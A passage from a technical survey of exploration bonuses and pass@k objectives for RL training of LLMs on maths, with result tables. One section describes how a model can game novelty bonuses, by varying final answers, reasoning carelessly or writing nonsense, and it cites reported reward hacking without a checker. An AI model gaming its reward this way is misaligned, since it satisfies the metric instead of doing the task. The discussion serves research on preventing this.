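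That extension, ED-GRPO, penalises $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ at each token, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the samples. The derivation ignores GRPO's clipping and assumes a large group of samples, so Li and colleagues present it as a motivating approximation.

Moving away from the previous policy doesn't necessarily make answers more varied. If every response had its own adjustable score, the term would push that score up in proportion to $\pi(y \mid x) - \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)$, the probability the response has gained since the last round. If training had raised the probability of a familiar correct answer from 90 to 95 per cent, the term would push that answer's score higher still.

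In practice, though, the responses became more varied. The policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, fell rapidly under GRPO but stayed much higher under ED-GRPO. On s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult competition questions, Li and colleagues report that the share of distinct four-word sequences rose by 5.2 per cent with ED-iDPO and 47.0 per cent with ED-GRPO.

Small samples may explain the difference. A handful of solutions represents the whole previous policy, so the term lowers the probability of those solutions and raises the probability of everything else.

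The main experiments compared EDO with ETO (a form of online DPO), GRPO, and DAPO (a refinement of GRPO). In each cell, the first figure is accuracy with one answer and the second is accuracy with a majority vote among ten:

| Method | s1K, Qwen2.5-7B | s1K, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 37.0, 47.3 | 17.7, 26.7 | 73.2, 77.4 | 81.5, 89.2 |
| ED-iDPO | 36.9, 48.9 | 18.7, 28.6 | 73.0, 78.6 | 81.5, 88.9 |
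| GRPO | 35.1, 46.7 | 18.9, 27.3 | 74.2, 78.4 | 83.6, 88.7 |
| DAPO | 36.1, 48.1 | 18.3, 26.7 | 75.2, 78.4 | 82.1, 88.0 |
| ED-GRPO | 38.6, 48.4 | 21.0, 28.1 | 76.4, 79.4 | 86.3, 90.4 |

Li and colleagues report a gain of 1.0 to 1.3 per cent over the strongest baselines with voting, although the lead on s1K with Qwen is only 0.8 points. Each figure is also for the better of the two EDO versions, so the advantage is modest.

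The two versions appear to help in different ways. ED-iDPO is almost level with ETO on single answers but leads by an average of 1.1 points with voting, which is consistent with it mainly adding variety. ED-GRPO leads GRPO by 2.6 points on single answers but by only 1.3 with voting. Because its individual answers improved, greater variety at test time can't fully explain its gains. GEB's larger gains on hard problems are for pass@16 alone, so it remains unclear whether variety fully explains them.

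After training on s1K, the best EDO version also beat the best baseline across five mathematics tests outside its training data, by 1.5 points with Qwen and 1.1 with Llama, again with voting. Most of the lead with Qwen came from Minerva Math, where ED-GRPO scored 48.2 and ETO 42.3. The two methods tied on both AIME papers.

### Counting ideas instead of wordings

In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the tree search rule UCT counts visits to each piece of text separately, so it treats the same idea in different words as new. In one of their search trees, two branches made the same substitution and reached the same quadratic equation, while a third used a different identity. The search had visited the first branch eight times and each of the others once. UCT therefore gave the second and third branches the same exploration bonus, although only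 the third offered a new idea.

They call this count fragmentation, and they analyse its cost in a bandit where actions fall into groups with equal average rewards. Suppose inferior group $c$ contains $m_c$ versions of the same action, and its average reward is $\Delta_c$ below the best. Over a large number of rounds $T$, the regret with separate and shared counts is approximately

$$R_{\text{separate}} \approx 2 \ln T \sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c}, \qquad R_{\text{shared}} \approx 2 \ln T \sum_c \frac{1}{\Delta_c}$$

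If every bad idea has ten wordings, counting each wording separately eventually leads to ten times as much regret as counting them together. The theorem assumes that the learner knows which wordings express the same idea and that the best action has only one version. It also describes the limit of very long runs, whereas the searches in the experiments stopped after at most 128 iterations at test time.

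LPC-MCTS (learned pseudo-count MCTS) replaces UCT's visit counts with pseudo-counts from a coin-flip network that takes the policy's hidden states as input. To score a step, it keeps the 30 per cent of tokens that look least familiar, discards isolated ones and averages the rest. When selecting training data for the policy, it also favours completed solutions with low pseudo-counts.

LPC-MCTS uses a clipped objective like GRPO's instead of training on preference pairs. The advantage of each step is its value in the search tree minus the average reward for the problem. But the values come from the same kind of search that SVPO uses to build its pairs, so better exploration could in principle help both methods.

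The learned pseudo-counts carry some information about ideas. In one geometry problem, two branches with the same algebraic expansion had pseudo-counts of 11.8 and 12.5, while a branch based on Stewart's theorem had 8.5. In a larger test, 16 updates on one branch raised the pseudo-counts of related branches by 5.5 per cent and lowered those of unrelated ones by 3.2 per cent. These changes are in the right direction but far from full sharing, in which 16 more visits would raise a shared counter from 10 to 26.

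Zhang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with a code interpreter and tested them on five recent competitions. Scores are the average accuracy over 16 solutions per problem:

| Training | Method at test time | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Ordinary sampling | 21.63 | 51.96 |
| DAPO with an entropy bonus | Ordinary sampling | 23.92 | 53.38 |
| Standard MCTS | Ordinary sampling | 22.33 | 53.29 |
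| LPC-MCTS | Ordinary sampling | 24.25 | 54.00 |
| Standard MCTS | Standard MCTS | 27.83 | 62.13 |
| LPC-MCTS | Standard MCTS | 29.00 | 63.79 |
| LPC-MCTS | LPC-MCTS | 32.79 | 66.50 |

Using LPC-MCTS throughout beats standard MCTS by 4.96 points with the first model and 4.37 with the second. Most of that gain comes from better search at test time, since switching to learned counts with the same trained policy adds 3.79 and 2.71 points. Some of this gain may come from searches finishing more often, because the evaluation marked a problem wrong if the search had no solution by the iteration limit.

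The benefit for training is smaller. With ordinary sampling at test time, LPC-MCTS beats standard tree-search training by 1.9 and 0.7 points, and DAPO with an entropy bonus by only 0.3 and 0.6. A further experiment used ordinary visit counts during the training search but kept the preference for unfamiliar solutions when choosing training data. With standard MCTS at test time, this version scored higher than the full method on Qwen2.5-7B (30.63 against 29.00) but lower on Qwen3-4B (62.17 against 63.79). The evidence that learned counts improve what the model learns is therefore mixed.

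On questions that required looking up facts in Wikipedia, using LPC-MCTS throughout beat standard MCTS by only 2.3 and 1.7 points. The search trees for these questions had fewer than two effective first branches on average, compared with about four in mathematics, so shared counts had less repetition to remove.

The counts require little compute compared with the search. A full mathematics run took about 100 hours on eight GPUs, and LPC-MCTS added at most 20 per cent to training time. At test time, LPC-MCTS generated 22 per cent less text than standard MCTS with Qwen3-4B and 42 per cent less with Qwen2.5-7B, but took a similar time per solution.

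## Exploration bonuses when answers can be checked

In the tree-search experiments, counting ideas helped the search more than it helped the trained policy. Adding a novelty bonus to GRPO, which already learns from checked answers, influences the policy more directly, without a tree. The checker still determines which responses are correct, while the bonus changes how strongly training reinforces or penalises each one. Researchers have tried bonuses for unfamiliar final answers, hidden states, wording and weight updates. These bonuses encourage different kinds of exploration, and the model can earn each in different ways without reasoning better.

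### How diversity loss spreads

Song and colleagues first measured how plain GRPO changes the range of answers during training. They treated a training run as a series of attempts at the same questions, so ten passes through the data with 16 responses per question, for example, count as 160 attempts at each question. They then gave the untrained base model the same number of attempts and compared the results.

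The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on two sets of competition problems. The easy set has 7,500 problems from MATH, and the medium set has 3,840 from the data used to train DAPO. GRPO solved new questions faster than the base model at first, but its progress slowed, and the base model eventually solved more in total.

GRPO produced fewer distinct answers than the base model on unsolved questions. Training on those questions can't have caused the drop, because GRPO gets no reward signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If training on one question had no effect on the others, the model would keep answering unsolved questions as the base model does. Song and colleagues conclude that diversity loss spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. As training concentrates probability on the correct answers to solved questions, the model's answers to unsolved questions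 become less varied too.

This makes later discoveries less likely. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer to a hard question once in 200 attempts, and training on other questions reduces this to once in 1,000. The chance of finding the answer in the next 200 attempts falls from 63 to 18 per cent.

### Rewarding rare final answers

To counter this, Song and colleagues apply a UCB-style bonus to final answers, which are few enough to count:

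$$b(x, a) = \min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x, a)}}\right)$$

Here $N(x, a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ during training. A new answer gets a bonus of 1, an answer given four times gets 0.5, and one given 100 times gets 0.1. Training multiplies the bonus by a constant $c$ (0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen) and adds it to the GRPO advantage. Because this happens after GRPO has standardised the rewards, the bonus still has an effect when every response in the group is wrong.

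With plain UCB, the models solved more training questions, but only Llama trained on the easy set clearly improved on new questions. This bonus is always positive, so even an answer that has already failed 100 times is slightly reinforced. Song and colleagues therefore tried two ways of making the bonus negative for familiar answers.

UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of the other responses in the group, so an answer that has failed many times can still get a positive signal if the others have failed even more often.

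UCB-Con subtracts a constant $b_0$ instead. With $b_0 = 0.5$, the signal is positive for answers seen fewer than four times, zero at four and negative after that. Song and colleagues used this value for the medium set and $b_0 = 1$ for the easy set. Since the bonus is at most 1, the easy-set signal is zero for a new answer and negative for every repeat.

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update over all the responses a model could write, because the constant's upward and downward pushes cancel. So in theory, plain UCB and UCB-Con push the policy in the same direction on average, apart from a special rule for groups in which every answer is correct. Any other difference must come from which responses the model samples, and these runs sample only eight per question.

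UCB-Mean and UCB-Con switch the bonus off when all eight responses are correct. GRPO's advantages are zero for such a group, so the bonus would be the only training signal. Correct answers also become familiar, and a negative bonus would then train the model to avoid them.

### Penalising repetition within a batch

The UCB bonuses encourage historical exploration. For batch exploration, Song and colleagues ignore the record and penalise each response according to how many others in the same group of $n$ give the same answer:

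$$b_{\text{batch}}(i) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\{a_i = a_j\}$$

The sum counts the other responses with the same answer as response $i$. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding unique answers instead of penalising repeated ones, but this made no meaningful difference in training or testing.

To compare the four bonuses, suppose a model answers a question eight times and is always wrong. Seven responses give the answer 12, which the model has given 100 times so far, and one gives 20, which it has given 25 times. Before multiplication by $c$, the signals are:

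| Method | Each response with answer 12 | The response with answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| UCB-Mean | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| UCB-Con, $b_0 = 0.5$ | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Batch | −0.75 | 0 |

Only UCB-Con discourages both failed answers. The batch penalty does not apply to the answer 20 because it appears only once in this group, even though the model has already tried it 25 times.

### Accuracy and coverage after training

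Song and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and tested it on MATH-500, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They drew 32 responses per question. The table shows pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent, at the end of training:

| Method | Llama, easy | Llama, medium | Qwen, easy | Qwen, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5, 39.5 | 19.6, 36.2 | 38.1, 59.3 | 39.9, 58.0 |
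| UCB | 23.3, 42.5 | 20.8, 38.8 | 37.2, 58.2 | 39.2, 58.0 |
| UCB-Mean | 23.3, 41.4 | 22.1, 37.2 | 38.7, 58.6 | 40.7, 60.3 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8, 41.7 | 24.2, 39.3 | 39.1, 57.8 | 41.9, 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8, 42.6 | 22.7, 41.0 | 38.2, 61.0 | 41.2, 59.4 |

Averaged over the four settings, UCB-Con improves pass@1 the most, by 2.2 points over GRPO, and the batch penalty improves pass@32 the most, by 2.8 points. This fits the different aims of historical and batch exploration. Some individual differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. For example, GRPO's pass@1 with Qwen on the easy set has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, larger than UCB-Con's lead there.

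But GRPO's results also got worse late in training, which Song and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation. If each method stops at its best checkpoint, the comparison looks different:

| Method | Llama, easy | Llama, medium | Qwen, easy | Qwen, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.1, 46.5 | 21.8, 47.4 | 38.5, 63.4 | 40.3, 62.7 |
| UCB-Con | 24.2, 47.3 | 24.3, 44.8 | 39.5, 63.6 | 41.9, 64.2 |
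| Batch | 24.1, 46.7 | 22.9, 46.9 | 39.0, 62.9 | 41.3, 63.1 |

The average pass@32 is now almost identical, at 55.0 for GRPO and UCB-Con and 54.9 for the batch penalty. The gains in pass@1 remain, at 1.5 points for UCB-Con and 0.9 for the batch penalty. The bonuses therefore slowed a late loss of coverage, which early stopping would also have avoided, and made single answers slightly more accurate. More varied answers alone would have raised pass@32 but not pass@1.

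The batch penalty made answers more varied on unsolved questions, as intended. The model gave 5.4 distinct answers in a group of eight, compared with 4.8 under GRPO and 4.9 under UCB-Con. On solved questions, it gave about 2.3 under all three methods. These figures come from two seeds.

Song and colleagues also built a hard set from the questions that the base model failed in all 512 attempts, which left 996 questions for Llama. UCB-Con and the batch penalty had a larger advantage over GRPO on this set, both in questions solved and in distinct answers tried. However, training on it did not meaningfully improve results on the test questions with any method, including GRPO.

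### Novelty in hidden states

Counting answers is impractical for programs and proofs because they rarely repeat exactly. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Jens Tuyls and colleagues instead measure similarity with the language model's own hidden states. Their method, RepExp, averages the last layer's hidden state over all the tokens in a response and compresses the result with a random projection. Averaging was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the last or second-to-last token's hidden state.

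They first tested this measure without any training, so that nothing else could affect the result:

1. Generate a large pool of responses to a question, usually 6,400.
2. Select one response at random.
3. Compute the elliptical bonus of every response in the pool, relative to those already selected, and select the response with the highest.
4. Repeat the third step until the selection is full, and send the selected responses to the checker.

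The measure of success is how many checks it takes to find a correct response. Checking in random order takes $(N+1)/(m+1)$ checks on average when $m$ of the $N$ responses are correct. With 63 correct responses among 6,400, the average is about 100 checks.

For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved on random order by more than 50 per cent on GSM8K, MATH, MBPP+ (a set of Python tasks) and the Game of 24 (making 24 from four numbers). Strong models benefited in almost every case, while the weakest, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse. Tuyls and colleagues expected this, since a weak model's hidden states may be less informative. Gains were larger on harder questions, and on the hardest Game of 24 questions RepExp made the model Phi-4 three times as efficient.

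Selecting responses this way saves checks but not computation, as Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, ordinary sampling would find a correct response after generating about 100, whereas RepExp must generate all 6,400 before it can choose any. Like SpannerSampling, RepExp makes sense only when checks are expensive, as in protein design, where testing a candidate requires laboratory work. A preliminary experiment used software predictions of protein structure in place of laboratory tests. With 2,048 candidates per prompt, finding a plausible protein took an average of 240 checks in random order and 6.7 with RepExp.

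They also tried applying the bonus to each token as the model writes, which removes the need for a pool. On the 200 hardest solvable MATH questions, this method solved fewer questions than ordinary sampling when the budget was small, and it solved more only beyond about 500 to 650 responses. It also needs at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

### RepExp during training

For training, Tuyls and colleagues add the elliptical bonus to the reward before GRPO standardises it:

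$$r_i = R(x, y_i) + \beta\, b_i$$

In this formula, $R$ is the checker's score (0 or 1), $b_i$ is the elliptical bonus of response $i$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus (not of the KL penalty), set to 0.01. The bonus measures novelty only within the current group of eight responses. RepExp therefore keeps no record between passes, and its bonus encourages batch exploration.

A bonus between 0 and 1 with a weight of 0.01 is negligible beside a reward of 1 when a group has both right and wrong answers. But if all eight responses are correct, the bonuses are the only source of variation, and GRPO magnifies them by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven responses have a bonus of 0.5 and the eighth has 0.9, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, as large as that of a lone correct answer among eight. Much of RepExp's effect should therefore come from questions that the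 model already answers correctly every time, where the bonus favours unusual correct solutions over common ones.

The same magnification would occur in a group with only wrong answers, so training would strongly reinforce the most unusual wrong answer. Tuyls and colleagues found that a bonus for such groups hurt performance, so they switch it off for them. As a result, RepExp doesn't directly help the model find its first correct answer to a question.

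They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds and drew 256 responses per test question. As in earlier work, GRPO had a higher pass@k than the base model at small $k$ and a lower one at large $k$. RepExp kept most of the gain at small $k$ and matched or exceeded the base model at large $k$. On AIME 2024, its pass@80 equalled GRPO's pass@256, so it needed about a third as many attempts for the same coverage.

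RepExp's advantage over Unlikeliness, a simpler baseline, is less clear. Unlikeliness rewards correct responses more when the current policy gives them a low probability, and it needs no hidden states. On AIME 2024, RepExp was slightly behind Unlikeliness until $k = 64$ and ahead after that. Tuyls and colleagues left out three parts of the original Unlikeliness method, including a strong KL penalty that its creators had found useful for protecting pass@k. This makes the comparison between the two bonuses more direct, but it doesn't show that RepExp would beat the full method. AIME 2024 is also small, and Tuyls and colleagues used the same problems to choose the checkpoint and to report the result.

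The base model also gave the trained model's responses to MATH questions a lower probability than its own, whereas it gave responses from the GRPO-trained model a higher one. Tuyls and colleagues take the lower probability as a sign that exploration can lead to new behaviour. It could come from new lines of reasoning, but it could also come from unusual wording.

The bonus has since had mixed results on tasks without a checker. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories. A frozen copy of the model compares the stories using a growing list of criteria, or rubric. Adding RepExp reduced the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 73.9 to 60.0 per cent on one benchmark and from 69.3 to 48.9 on another. On a third, which tests whether a story includes required elements, the score rose from 80.9 to 82.2.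 Motwani and colleagues write that such bonuses sometimes help, especially when combined with a second bonus that rewards stories for making the other stories easier to predict. But even with both bonuses, the win rates were lower than with neither.

### Curiosity

Curiosity bonuses treat a response as new if a network predicts it poorly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the best-known version, random network distillation. One network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to predict its output. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar inputs and shrinks as the second network trains on similar ones, so it can serve as a bonus. Random network distillation resembles the coin-flip method, which also trains a network on random targets, but its error does not translate directly into a count.

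Other researchers have applied random network distillation to reasoning paths. Tuyls and colleagues wrote that such methods had shown early promise in learning from fewer samples, but they knew of no test of whether the methods help a model reason beyond its base model. The extra networks also complicate large training runs.

*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, uses the policy itself instead of a separate predictor. Its bonus grows with the perplexity of a response, which measures how surprising the text is to the model that wrote it. Perplexity is about 1.1 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5. The measure ignores the results of earlier attempts, so a clumsy phrase that the model rarely uses remains surprising even if it has led to wrong answers many times.

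Rewarding surprise alone could teach a model to write improbable nonsense, so *CDE* limits the bonus to $|r|/\kappa$, where $r$ is the original reward and $\kappa$ is a constant. If wrong answers have a reward of 0, their limit is also 0, so only correct answers can earn the bonus.

### New directions for the update

Two solutions can look different and still change the model in the same way. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, therefore define novelty by the update that a response would cause. Their method, G²RL, estimates the direction of that update from the model's last layer, without an extra backward pass. For each token in the response, it takes the vector that the output layer stores for that token and subtracts the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A token predicted with near certainty contributes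 almost nothing, while a surprising token contributes a lot. G²RL then averages the results over the response.

If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the directions of responses $i$ and $j$, the novelty score is

$$\nu_i = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} S_{ij}^2}$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ sum to one, and each correct response gets about seven times the weight of each wrong one. A response with a similarity of 0.9 to all the others scores 0.44, and one with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.995. Because the similarity is squared, an exactly opposite direction counts as no more novel than an identical one.

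G²RL then multiplies the reward, which is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, by a factor that increases with novelty, so novelty increases both the reward for correct responses and the penalty for wrong ones. Liang and colleagues reason that a wrong response similar to the correct ones is probably a near miss and deserves a lighter penalty. This addresses Deng and colleagues' earlier finding that penalising near misses can hold back correct solutions.

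When every response is wrong, the rule penalises novelty. Suppose the factor runs from 1 for the least novel response to 2 for the most novel. The rewards then run from −1 to −2. After GRPO subtracts their average, the least novel response gets a positive advantage and the most novel gets a negative one. By these formulas, G²RL encourages exploration among correct solutions but discourages new attempts at unsolved problems.

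Liang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 7,500 MATH problems with 16 responses each. They compared G²RL with GRPO, an entropy bonus and EVOL-RL, which judges novelty with a separate text-embedding model. These are the pass@1 and pass@16 scores for the larger model, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9, 90.8 | 47.9, 75.1 | 12.4, 31.1 | 10.0, 32.5 |
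| Entropy bonus | 79.0, 93.2 | 50.5, 79.5 | 17.8, 40.0 | 16.1, 41.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 80.0, 93.5 | 50.9, 81.9 | 19.4, 42.4 | 17.5, 39.8 |
| G²RL | 80.8, 93.6 | 52.3, 82.0 | 19.9, 43.8 | 20.1, 45.0 |

All three bonuses beat GRPO on every test, for both single answers and sets of 16. The differences between the bonuses are much smaller. G²RL's largest lead in pass@16, on AIME 2025, is about one problem out of 30, and Liang and colleagues give no error bars. They also report a pass@16 of 89.2 per cent on GPQA, compared with 81.2 per cent for GRPO, but GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 99 per cent.

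Two measures of variety gave opposite results. On AIME 2025 problems, the average similarity between the update directions of two responses was 0.21 under GRPO and 0.06 under G²RL. But a text-embedding model rated G²RL's responses as slightly more alike, with a similarity of 0.77 against 0.74 for GRPO's. A bonus based on text embeddings would therefore have scored the GRPO responses as more varied, although the GRPO model solved fewer problems.

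### Why entropy can rise without new ideas

The simplest of these methods is an entropy bonus, which adds the average entropy of the model's token predictions to the training objective. This keeps the model from putting too much probability on a few tokens. It requires no record of past answers or comparison between responses.

But most tokens in a solution have little to do with its main idea. Suppose that at 20 points in an algebraic solution, the model could write either "so" or "therefore" with equal probability. Each choice adds 0.69 to the total entropy, and together they produce about a million versions of the text, all with the same algebra. Suppose the model also chooses between algebra and geometry at the start, and picks geometry 1 per cent of the time. Raising that to 50 per cent would add 0.64 to the entropy. Adding another choice between two equally likely synonyms would add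 0.69, so the bonus slightly favours varying the wording over trying geometry more often.

Liang and colleagues observed something similar in training. With the entropy bonus, entropy kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that much of the extra variety did not help solve the problems. The bonus still raised pass@1 by 2 to 6 points over GRPO in the table above. With the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised pass@1 by at most 2.1 points and lowered pass@16 on two of the four tests.

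A method can also improve accuracy without raising entropy much. Partway through training Qwen on the medium set, Song and colleagues measured a token entropy of 0.095 under GRPO and 0.100 under UCB-Con. This difference is well within the variation between seeds, but UCB-Con ended with higher accuracy. The choice between two solution methods may happen at a few tokens, and averaging over hundreds of others would hide a change in entropy there.

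### How a model can game a bonus

A model games a bonus when it learns to collect the bonus without exploring usefully. When the bonus depends on counts of final answers, the easiest way to do this is to keep the reasoning unchanged and write a different number at the end. Song and colleagues block this by masking the final answer during the update, so that training changes the probability of the reasoning but not directly that of the answer that follows it. A model could still learn to reason carelessly, since random arithmetic errors also produce new answers.

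Novelty measures based on hidden states can favour nonsense. When Tuyls and colleagues generated their pool of responses at a high temperature, RepExp no longer improved on random selection. They suspect that incoherent text has novel hidden states but rarely contains a correct answer. Perplexity and entropy have the same weakness, because garbled text is improbable. Response length can also matter, as Bai and colleagues suspected when COPO's responses grew longer.

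A reliable checker limits how much an exploration bonus can encourage nonsense, because a model that writes nonsense loses the reward for correct answers, which is usually worth more than the bonus. The risk is greater without a checker. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewards computed without any known answer tend to lead to reward hacking or a collapse in diversity. Even with a checker, the bonus must be small enough not to outweigh correctness and large enough to change what the model tries. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) note in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that entropy and count-based bonuses need careful tuning for this reason, and they prefer to reward sets of answers directly.

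The usual safeguards against rewarding nonsense also weaken, remove or reverse the incentive to try something new on problems the model has never solved. *CDE* ties the size of the bonus to the reward, G²RL multiplies the two, and RepExp gives no bonus when the whole group is wrong. The count-based bonuses of Song and colleagues keep the incentive, and their models did solve more of the hardest training questions. But these bonuses are also the most vulnerable to invented answers, because on such questions only novelty distinguishes one response from another.

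## Rewarding sets of answers instead of single answers

Takashiro and colleagues prefer to score several answers together and work out each answer's credit from the joint score, rather than use exploration bonuses. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops this idea as set reinforcement learning, in which all the answers in a set share one reward. What training encourages then depends on the scoring rule. The simplest score is pass@k, which is 1 if at least one answer in the set is correct and 0 otherwise.

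### Credit for one answer under pass@k

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a set of $n$ answers scores $1-(1-p)^n$ on average. A set that contains a given correct answer always scores 1. A set that contains a given wrong answer scores 1 only if one of the other $n-1$ succeeds, which has probability $1-(1-p)^{n-1}$. An answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets:

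$$A_{\text{correct}} = (1-p)^n, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = (1-p)^n - (1-p)^{n-1}$$

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use these formulas to show that a wrong answer can never gain credit under pass@k. The table compares sets of eight with ordinary training, where a correct answer's credit is $1-p$ and a wrong one's is $-p$ (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation):

| Success probability | Ordinary credit: correct, wrong | Credit in sets of eight: correct, wrong |
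|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99, −0.01 | 0.92, −0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.90, −0.10 | 0.43, −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.004, −0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.10, −0.90 | 0.00000001, −0.00000009 |

As $p$ approaches 1, the signal vanishes because the other seven answers almost always include a correct one.

### Harder problems, not different answers

In every row, the credit in sets of eight is the ordinary credit times $(1-p)^7$, so on any single problem pass@k training pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, express the scaling as a weight of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ on each problem's ordinary gradient. For $k=8$, the weight is 7.5 at a success probability of 0.01, 3.8 at 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.5. It is above 1 for problems that the model solves less than about 26 per cent of the time, so these gain influence and the rest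 lose it.

The $k$ samples in pass@k are independent draws from one policy, so they cannot coordinate. With right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k depends on the policy only through its success probability, as *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A model that solves a problem by one method 20 per cent of the time therefore has the same pass@k as a model that solves it by each of four methods 5 per cent of the time. This weakens another motivation for pass@k training, given by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, that the model will learn to write $k$ different solutions.

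Variety can still increase indirectly. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the policy's entropy fell to a low value under ordinary training but stayed fairly high under pass@k training. One possible reason is that pass@k training barely updates the model on problems it already solves. Song and colleagues traced diversity loss to those problems.

### Estimating the gradient

$p$ is unknown during training, so a method has to estimate credit from the answers it samples. Chen and colleagues first split the answers into separate groups of $k$ and gave each answer its group's credit. They then drew overlapping groups at random, which made better use of the same samples, and finally derived a formula that averages over every possible group. With eight answers and $k=4$, there are 70 possible groups. If five or more of the answers are correct, every group contains a correct answer and the problem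 contributes nothing to training.

Max@k is the counterpart of pass@k for graded rewards, such as the share of software tests a program passes. It is the expected highest reward among $k$ answers. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived unbiased estimates of its gradient for any $k$ up to the number of samples. The version they tested, called PKPO, credits each answer with the amount by which its reward exceeds the highest among $k-1$ others, or zero if it doesn't, averaged over groups of others.

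Takashiro and colleagues showed in 2026 that this adds avoidable noise, since even a mediocre batch pushes some answers up and none down. Their method, MaxPO, computes each answer's credit by taking the average best reward in groups of $k$ that include the answer and subtracting the average in groups that exclude it. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and $k=4$. Ignoring a constant factor, PKPO gives the correct answer a credit of 1 and each wrong one 0. MaxPO gives the correct answer 1 and each wrong one $3/7 - 4/7 = -1/7$, so its credits sum to zero.

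With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MaxPO reduced an approximate measure of gradient variance by 77.4 per cent compared with PKPO. Average pass@256 across five mathematics tests was 2.4 per cent higher with that model and 5.2 per cent higher with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO remained competitive at very small $k$. Takashiro and colleagues also proved that, within each problem, the formula from Chen and colleagues assigns credit in the same proportions as MaxPO, so the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each problem.

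A related objective continues to give weight to easier problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to maximise $\log p$, and its estimator averages the update over the correct answers only. *RL2ML* (2026) writes the resulting objective as a sum of pass@1, pass@2 and so on, with each pass@k divided by $k$. With eight samples, a problem's weight is 5.7 at a success probability of 0.1 and 1.1 at 0.9. Under pass@8, the weight at 0.9 is less than a millionth.

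### Gains and costs of pass@k training

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@k in per cent:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7, 10.1 | 10.9, 21.6 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9, 21.3 | 45.2, 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9, 29.8 | 44.5, 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8, 40.6 | 46.8, 57.9 |

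The two-stage schedule helped the smaller model far more than the larger one. Much of the smaller model's gain came from cryptographic puzzles, where it scored 96.9 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent after ordinary training. The larger model reached 95.8 per cent on those puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training therefore seems most useful when ordinary training makes little progress, although the second stage may account for part of the gain.

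Chen and colleagues conclude that pass@k training does not harm pass@1, but Barakat and colleagues found that it can. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on pass@8 in five separate runs, and on average pass@8 rose by 1.65 points while pass@1 fell by 2.40. On any single problem, raising one metric also raises the other, so the conflict must come from how training on some problems affects others. Pass@8 training gives most weight to hard problems, and updates that help with those can make the model worse at easier ones. The average gradients for pass@1 and pass@8 pointed in slightly similar directions at the start of training and in partly opposite directions by the end.

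Walder and Karkhanis found the same trade-off with Gemma 2 9B on competition mathematics. Training for $k=8$ instead of $k=1$ raised pass@16 from 42.6 to 48.4 per cent but lowered pass@1 from 22.2 to 20.7. They report that changing $k$ during training can improve both, which fits the success of the two-stage schedule.

### Poly-EPO step by step

To reward variety directly, a set's score has to depend on how its answers differ. Poly-EPO (polychromic exploratory policy optimisation), from Stanford University, does this in five steps:

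1. The model writes $N$ answers to a problem. The mathematics experiments used $N=8$.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads all the answers together and clusters them by strategy. Its instructions are to ignore wording and final answers, so a slip in arithmetic doesn't count as a new strategy.
3. The algorithm forms every subset of $n$ answers. With $n=4$ there are 70.
4. Each subset's score is its mean reward times its diversity, which is the number of distinct clusters divided by $n$:

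$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i)\right) \times \frac{\text{distinct clusters}}{n}$$

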